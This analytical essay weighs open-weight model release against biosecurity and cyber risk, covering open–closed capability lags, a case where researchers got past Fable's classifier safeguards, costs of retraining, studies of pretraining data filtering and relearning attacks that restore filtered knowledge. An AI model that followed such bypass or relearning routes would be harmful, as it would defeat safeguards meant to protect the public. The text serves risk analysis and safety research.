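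Most leading open models now come from China. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish theirs, while ByteDance keeps its top products closed. Alibaba has long published models, but by April 2026 it had kept its best one private for the first time. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* treats Alibaba's choice as a business decision, because other companies kept publishing and the government had not stopped them.

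These choices largely determine how much withholding a model in the United States achieves. If OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a model private and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent four months later, withholding it delays an attacker by four months. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the same decision would delay attackers for much longer.

### How much time withholding buys

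Researchers have measured how long the best open models take to match the best closed ones. This lag is a rough estimate of how long withholding a leading model keeps equally capable weights off the internet.

| What the lag measures | Lag | Who measured it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Short computer-security tasks | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
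| Long simulated attacks on a network | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| A computer-security index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

Epoch AI bases its general figure on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 70 short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated attacks.

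AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, suggests that the gap has not kept shrinking quickly, but it does not clearly contradict AISI's conclusion because the tests were different. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

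On these measures, withholding a model's weights can delay access to its capabilities by at most four to seven months, and only the leading developer can achieve the full delay. If a company's model is already three months behind the leader, keeping it private would delay access by one to four months. If its model only equals the best open one, as was roughly true of gpt-oss, withholding it would cause no delay.

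Neither lag measures biological risk. A general index can hide large differences between subjects. A model trained on data with biology filtered out could match the leading models at programming but be years behind them at virology, and another model could show the opposite pattern. AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. Its tasks also happen entirely on computers, so a model can complete a simulated attack by itself, whereas a user who gets a good answer to a biology question still has to do the laboratory work.

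A lag in months also doesn't measure risk, because the formula depends on how much a model changes someone's chance of success. Four months of progress might make no difference to a novice who cannot follow the instructions anyway, but quite a lot to a trained biologist working outside her speciality. Estimating the biological lag would require the same biology tests for every leading open and closed model, and preferably trials with people. OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison comes closest. The worst-case version of gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3's release, but by then OpenAI had a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology.

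Short lags also leave defenders little time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster. Biological defences are slower to improve, so a four-month delay is usually worth less in biology.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

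OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 by model size, while Anthropic staged its June 2026 release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by type of user. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the two share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer protections, to trusted partners who defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered Fable to everyone, but with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests or answers.

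This arrangement is possible only if the developer hosts the model. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, users could have removed the protections and everyone would have had something close to Mythos.

Even so, researchers at Amazon bypassed the protections within days, which let Fable search for software flaws and produce attacks. The US government then barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. It argued that Amazon's workaround had not unlocked anything unique to Mythos, and that other public models could do the same. The government did not accept this marginal-risk argument at the time.

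The restrictions ended in stages. In late June, Anthropic restored Mythos to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to find and deal with security risks before others reported them, and to give the government earlier access to models that could affect national security. ITPro reports that Anthropic now blocks the workaround in most cases and gives anyone who tries it a less capable model. Anthropic admits that it will also flag more harmless requests.

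The White House similarly asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Anthropic blocked most uses of the workaround within about three weeks, which no developer could have done with published weights. But the ban also affected many people who had done nothing wrong, because the government chose a criterion that Anthropic could not check. A provider can apply an access rule based on nationality, profession or purpose only as precisely as it can verify those facts about its users.

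Vetted access could serve life scientists as Glasswing serves people who defend software. A vaccine researcher whose ordinary questions set off a biology classifier would go through the same kind of checks as someone requesting a Level 3 or Level 4 tool. The provider could then relax the biology filter for her account and leave the computer-security filter in place, a selective form of access that isn't possible with downloaded weights. The provider could also see whether her questions drifted away from her project. This approach would have the same weaknesses as managed access to biological tools.

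### The case for open weights

The ban greatly strengthened the argument that open weights protect users from losing access to a model. A company or hospital that builds on a hosted model can lose it overnight through no fault of its own, and one outside the United States can lose it because of where it is. A music-software founder quoted in Dawn said losing Fable made him see open models as an alternative. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same version for as long as they like, and the provider cannot raise its price or read their inputs and outputs.

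Users may have been moving to open models before the ban. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. The ban came only in June, so it cannot explain much of the fall. Price is a likelier reason. AISI found that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Price differences that large can determine whether a small laboratory is able to use a model at all.

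Open weights also help safety research. AISI, which warns about open weights more than most, says some of its work requires access to weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings cannot do so through a hosted interface that returns only text. Open models also reduce the power of the few companies that own the best closed ones.

Another argument for release is that it helps defenders. Gokaslan and colleagues published their copy of GPT-2 partly because the best detectors of machine-written text at the time were themselves language models. They reasoned that if attackers could easily build such a model, defenders should have one too. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release helped detection but objected that it also enabled misuse and that no detector was perfect. Three months later OpenAI released the full model, giving help with detection as one of its reasons. The argument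 is weaker in biology, because a health authority with the same language model as an attacker still would not know which disease to prepare for.

GPT-2's history gives advocates of openness some reason to distrust warnings. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Nine months later, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Developers who warn about every new model will be wrong most of the time, and each mistake denies many people something useful. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model could be far worse and would be permanent. Past false alarms are therefore a good reason to ask for evidence each time, but they do not show that a more capable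 model is safe to release.

When an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another barely changes an attacker's chances, but it leaves honest users with fewer choices. If American companies publish no weights, people who need open models will use Chinese ones, which may matter a good deal to governments that worry about relying on Chinese technology.

Many companies now publicly oppose restrictions on open-weight models. In July 2026, Anthropic, whose own Claude models are closed, and the chip maker Nvidia opposed blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter opposing regulation of open weights. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers have a commercial interest in open models.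 It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. The companies' positions are therefore weak evidence about how risky open weights are.

None of this justifies publishing a model that is well ahead of every open one in biology. Most of the benefits would remain if the developer waited until it had tested the worst case, or until an equivalent model was public. The users who lost Fable for three weeks needed reliable access to a good model, and a four-month-old one would have been enough for many of them.

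### What the law can still reach

Governments have so far found it easier to restrict hosted models than open ones. The US Commerce Department could get Fable switched off because Anthropic ran it. It had no such power over the open model GLM-5.2, which came out at about the same time and did nearly as well as the leading closed models on several tests. Such rules burden most the developers who have kept the most control over their models, and they give customers another reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off.

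The White House has considered banning particular Chinese open models rather than all of them, according to the report that The Decoder cites. Banning a model that is already public would stop American companies from selling or using it openly, but it would do almost nothing to stop a determined actor, who could download a copy from abroad or already has one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

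A rule requiring a licence before publication would come early enough to matter, but in the United States it might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless. This would probably mean clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal, similar to what Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data. An American rule would also not bind developers in China.

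China's own government could do that. In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover some hosted services, such as websites and developer interfaces. The ministries set a consultation period ending on 15 November, and the final rules will determine which transfers need a licence.

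If the rules cover published weights, they could lower q for future models more than anything an American developer can do alone. A few months earlier, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania had predicted in Dawn's report that China would not want models as capable as Mythos to be open either. The proposal fits his prediction, though a government may restrict exports to protect an industry as well as to prevent misuse. Researchers and small companies abroad would lose access to future releases, as attackers would, and the models that Chinese companies have already published would stay in circulation.

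## Does the reasoning hold for training corpora?

Carter and Butchello point out that publishing a model's code and corpus while withholding its weights protects the model only if retraining it is too expensive. For a language model, that depends mainly on its size, and the cost is fairly easy to estimate.

### What retraining costs

Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Tokens are the words and parts of words into which the model divides its text. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model predicts a token, and in four more when the training program works out how to correct the prediction. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens therefore needs

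6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

A processor that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 175,000 hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $350,000.

The assumed speed is realistic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Each processor ran at 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but the training took 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of six, mostly because the program repeated some calculations to save memory. Each processor therefore did almost exactly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

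The table gives the cost of four training runs. The last is on the scale of a leading model.

| Training run | Useful operations | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Whom the cost alone would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of O'Brien and colleagues' models | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,632 | $31,000 | People with little money |
| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | $350,000 | Most people acting alone |
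| 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 800,000 | $1.6 million | Most small groups |
| A leading model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million | Everyone except states and large companies |

These sums cover the computing for one successful run, but not salaries, failed attempts, or the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. O'Brien and colleagues did all their training runs under a contract worth $476,000, about 15 times the calculated cost of one run. They were training many versions, so someone copying a finished recipe should need less money, but would probably need more than one attempt.

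An organised group with money could pay to train the 7-billion-parameter model, but it would have little reason to, because it can download the weights of much better models for free. The leading model is worth copying, but training it would occupy 100,000 processors for nearly five months, so publishing its corpus would mainly help states and rival companies. Publication could still help smaller groups if a rival company trained an equivalent model and released the weights.

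Withholding a corpus therefore does little to stop most determined actors from recreating a model. The stronger reason to withhold a corpus is that an attacker might want the text itself, either to read or to train an existing model further. How much the text would help depends on the kind of corpus.

### Three kinds of corpus

Most of a language model's training text comes from the public web. Publishing such a corpus saves others who train models the work of downloading the pages and removing duplicates and junk. It does little for an attacker who wants a particular fact, because using a search engine is faster than looking through hundreds of millions of documents. The corpus might preserve a page that has since disappeared from the web, so q, the attacker's chance of getting an equivalent without the corpus, is slightly below 100%.

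Specialist data that a developer has commissioned or licensed are harder to get elsewhere, but that alone does not make them dangerous. A licensed archive of novels may be impossible to obtain without paying, but it does not help an attacker. Detailed answers that experts wrote about hazardous laboratory work could be both hard to replace and useful for an attack.

The third kind of corpus is a by-product of safety work. A developer that filters hazardous passages out of its training data ends up with a collection of those passages. Each one may be public, but the developer has already searched for them and judged which ones matter. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter rejected, even though their work covered only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

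The table applies the uplift formula to the imaginary small group, whose chance of success starts at 0.1%. The numbers are again invented. Uplift and the last column are in percentage points.

| What the developer publishes | Chance with it | Uplift | q | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the public web | 0.15% | 0.05 | 98% | 0.001 |
| New specialist data on a hazardous subject | 0.4% | 0.3 | 10% | 0.27 |
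| Hazardous passages sorted out of the web text | 0.2% | 0.1 | 40% | 0.06 |

In this example, the sorted passages add 60 times as much as the whole corpus, although every one of them is already in it. The group could have found them itself, but it might have lacked the time or the knowledge to recognise them. This advantage will probably shrink as language models get better at searching and sorting text, because more groups will be able to compile such a collection themselves.

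A more precise filter does less damage to what a model learns, but the documents it rejects form a more dangerous collection. O'Brien and colleagues' crudest filter rejected 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. A version that rejected only documents it scored as more likely than not to be hazardous removed 0.94%. The larger set would contain a lot of ordinary biology, so an attacker would still have to sort it. A developer should delete the more dangerous collection or guard it closely, and take similar care with the filter, which could be used to find the same passages in public text.

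### Whether filtering removes the knowledge

Filtering is worth this trouble only if a model trained on the remaining text lacks the hazardous knowledge. Three research groups have tested this by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and from AISI, used a two-stage filter. The first stage selects documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and the second uses a small classifier to check whether each one is about a hazardous subject. Their strictest filter skips the classifier and removes every document the first stage selects.

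In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above a threshold.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, so a sensitive phrase can be cut from an article and the rest kept. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

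| Study | Parameters | Unwanted knowledge | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | 6.9 billion | Down from 43.0% to 35.4% on multiple-choice questions, and from 36.3% to 24.4% on a harder version | Average of four general tests down from 56.05% to 55.53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Down from 33.7% to 30.8% on multiple-choice questions | No significant drop |
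| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Close to guessing on two medical examinations | Slightly worse at biology, no noticeable loss in other subjects |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two studies' questions. In the harder version of O'Brien and colleagues' test, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing. Its higher multiple-choice score may partly reflect skill at taking tests. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues probably remained.

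Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction, counting only the part of the score above chance. By the same measure, two-thirds of the knowledge remained. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with, so it is hard to say how the filter would affect a leading model. Performance on artificial examples was a poor guide to choosing a filter. The classifier that did best on them did badly on real documents, and when it was added as a second stage, the trained model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than with no filtering.

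After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. These figures measure how little the model knows when training ends, and an attacker would not need 7,000 times as much computing to teach it the subject. The effect of filtering grew with model size across the range they tested, but they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through. When they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

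None of these experiments measured whether a person could do more harm with the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge in models that were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that a model may work out general knowledge from harmless-looking pieces of text, and that researchers do not know whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from data that has passed a filter.

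### How easily a model can relearn

Whoever has the weights can train the model further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text, and their filtered models resisted the training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on harmless text quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models, so a company that adapts an open filtered model to its own documents would not restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

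One attempt at such an attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs less than $100 at $2 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a short attack can probably run a longer one, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The research papers and test questions they used as a harmless stand-in, including material on other subjects, had cost their makers more than $200,000. A published collection of hazardous passages would remove much of that obstacle, so a developer that releases filtered weights has a particular reason not to release what it filtered out.

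Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover the filtered knowledge. But as models grew, filtering weakened more slowly than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as an unlearned model did.

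Developers may be able to improve on filtering by making a model worse at a subject while it trains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. Teaching falsehoods seems less promising, since O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately wrong biology and found no convincing improvement over filtering.

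These results look better than those for Evo 2, where a weekend's work partly restored the missing ability, but the comparison is unreliable. The experiments used different measures, and nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had left the viral genomes in its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by training protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measuring what it takes to restore the lost ability. Until researchers have made that comparison for more kinds of biological tool, a developer should not assume that a result from text applies to DNA or proteins.

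### When the user supplies the text

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers, choosing ones that a non-expert should find hard to answer alone but easy with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. A method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

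O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the text with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model adds less. That is a fair point about a short abstract, but a novice may not understand a long technical paper, and language models are good at explaining them. Filtering reduces what the model can recall on its own, but it does much less to stop the model from helping with documents that an attacker already has. Agents that can search the web also make it easier to give the model such documents.

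A developer that hosts its model can use this weakness to manage access. It could train the model without the hazardous text and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest instead giving the public a filtered model and approved users a fully capable one. The developer could make the second model by adding the missing text late in training, which would cost much less than training it from scratch. A vaccine researcher would then lose little. If the developer published the weights, it could still keep the library private, but it could not stop other people from supplying their own documents.

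### What open corpora give researchers

For their filtering experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained on DCLM, an open collection of web text, so other people can repeat the experiment with a different filter. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Chen and colleagues' filtering study, because neither the corpus nor the model's size is public.

The Allen Institute for AI released every stage of training for its Olmo 3 language models, including the data, code and intermediate model versions, rather than only the final corpus (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Researchers can compare versions from before and after a particular batch of data to see when an ability appeared. They can also trace a model's written reasoning back to the training text, which can help distinguish something the model worked out from something it had read. The 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed every other fully open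 base model at its release, so these studies no longer have to rely on very weak models.

Open data also let outsiders check a developer's claims. If a developer says it removed hazardous biology, an auditor with the corpus can search for what the developer missed. With the weights alone, the auditor can only prompt the model, and a poor answer might mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that training has suppressed it.

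Many companies have reasons unrelated to biosecurity for keeping their training data secret. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that they want to protect their competitive position and worry about copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which Biderman helped to produce, addresses the copyright problem by collecting eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Rathi and Radford later used medical papers from the corpus to test how quickly their filtered models could relearn medicine, so an open corpus helped to measure the limits of a safeguard.

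Most of this research does not need the hazardous passages. A scientist studying how models learn grammar or arithmetic can use a corpus without them. People who study filters need examples of what a filter should catch, but they can often use a substitute topic such as medicine. When they need the real passages, the developer can give a few researchers access in a secure environment, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the most hazardous biological data.

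### What disclosure rules require

Two widely discussed rules on training data ask for different amounts of information, and neither requires a developer to publish its whole corpus.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets, the most heavily used websites and general descriptions of other sources, such as licensed or machine-generated data. A publisher can tell from the summary whether a company probably used its articles, but nobody could rebuild the corpus from it.

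The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, is a voluntary standard for anyone who wants to call an AI system open source. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers must say where to get any training data that is public or available from third parties, including for a fee. They may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, as long as they describe it.

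This second standard is meant to make a model easier to reproduce, but it adds little risk because a developer that meets it has already published the weights. The AI Act's summary helps an attacker even less. Neither rule therefore conflicts with keeping a small collection of hazardous passages private, although a developer that described such a collection in great detail could help someone reassemble it.

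Neither rule does much to help a government find out whether filtering worked. *Deep Ignorance* reports that several leading developers say they filter harmful content, but none gives precise details of what or how much it removed, or how it checked the result. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies the same gaps in the documents that accompany new models, and adds that they often omit how much computing the filtering took. Disclosure rules should cover the share of documents removed, the filter's error rates and the results of relearning tests, all of which a developer could publish without revealing any hazardous passages.

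### Should the rule for biological data apply to text?

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict hazardous pathogen data that scientists have yet to produce but leave existing data unrestricted. The exemption for existing data suits text very well, because public text exists in so many copies that restricting one would hardly lower q.

It would also be very hard to decide which text to restrict. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms flagged about 35 million of the 410 million documents in their main corpus. Training a model without those documents lowered its scores on general tests by about half a percentage point. A law that barred people from reading them would be absurd, since many are ordinary medicine and biology. Developers don't need to worry much about false positives when they filter a corpus, because everyone can still read what they leave out.

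The first half of the rule needs more care here, because new text can take much less work to produce than new biological measurements. If one expert can write an explanation in an afternoon, so can another, and q may be high even though the text is new. A restriction makes most sense for text that depends on rare expertise or unpublished experiments, such as specialist answers that a company commissions to train or test its models. Companies usually keep this material private anyway, so a rule against publishing it would do science little harm. Doctors and health officials also need new research papers, so decisions about restricting those belong with journals and biosecurity reviewers, as in the H5N1 dispute, rather than with whoever compiles a corpus.

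The rule also has a gap, because a strict reading would exempt hazardous passages sorted out of public text as existing data. The collection may be more useful to an attacker than anything else in the corpus, so it would be better to treat it as new data, even when every passage in it is old. Text has no convenient labels like virus family, but a rule could cover any collection of text that somebody selected for being hazardous. That would apply to few people, mainly developers and safety researchers, and they would know they had made such a collection.
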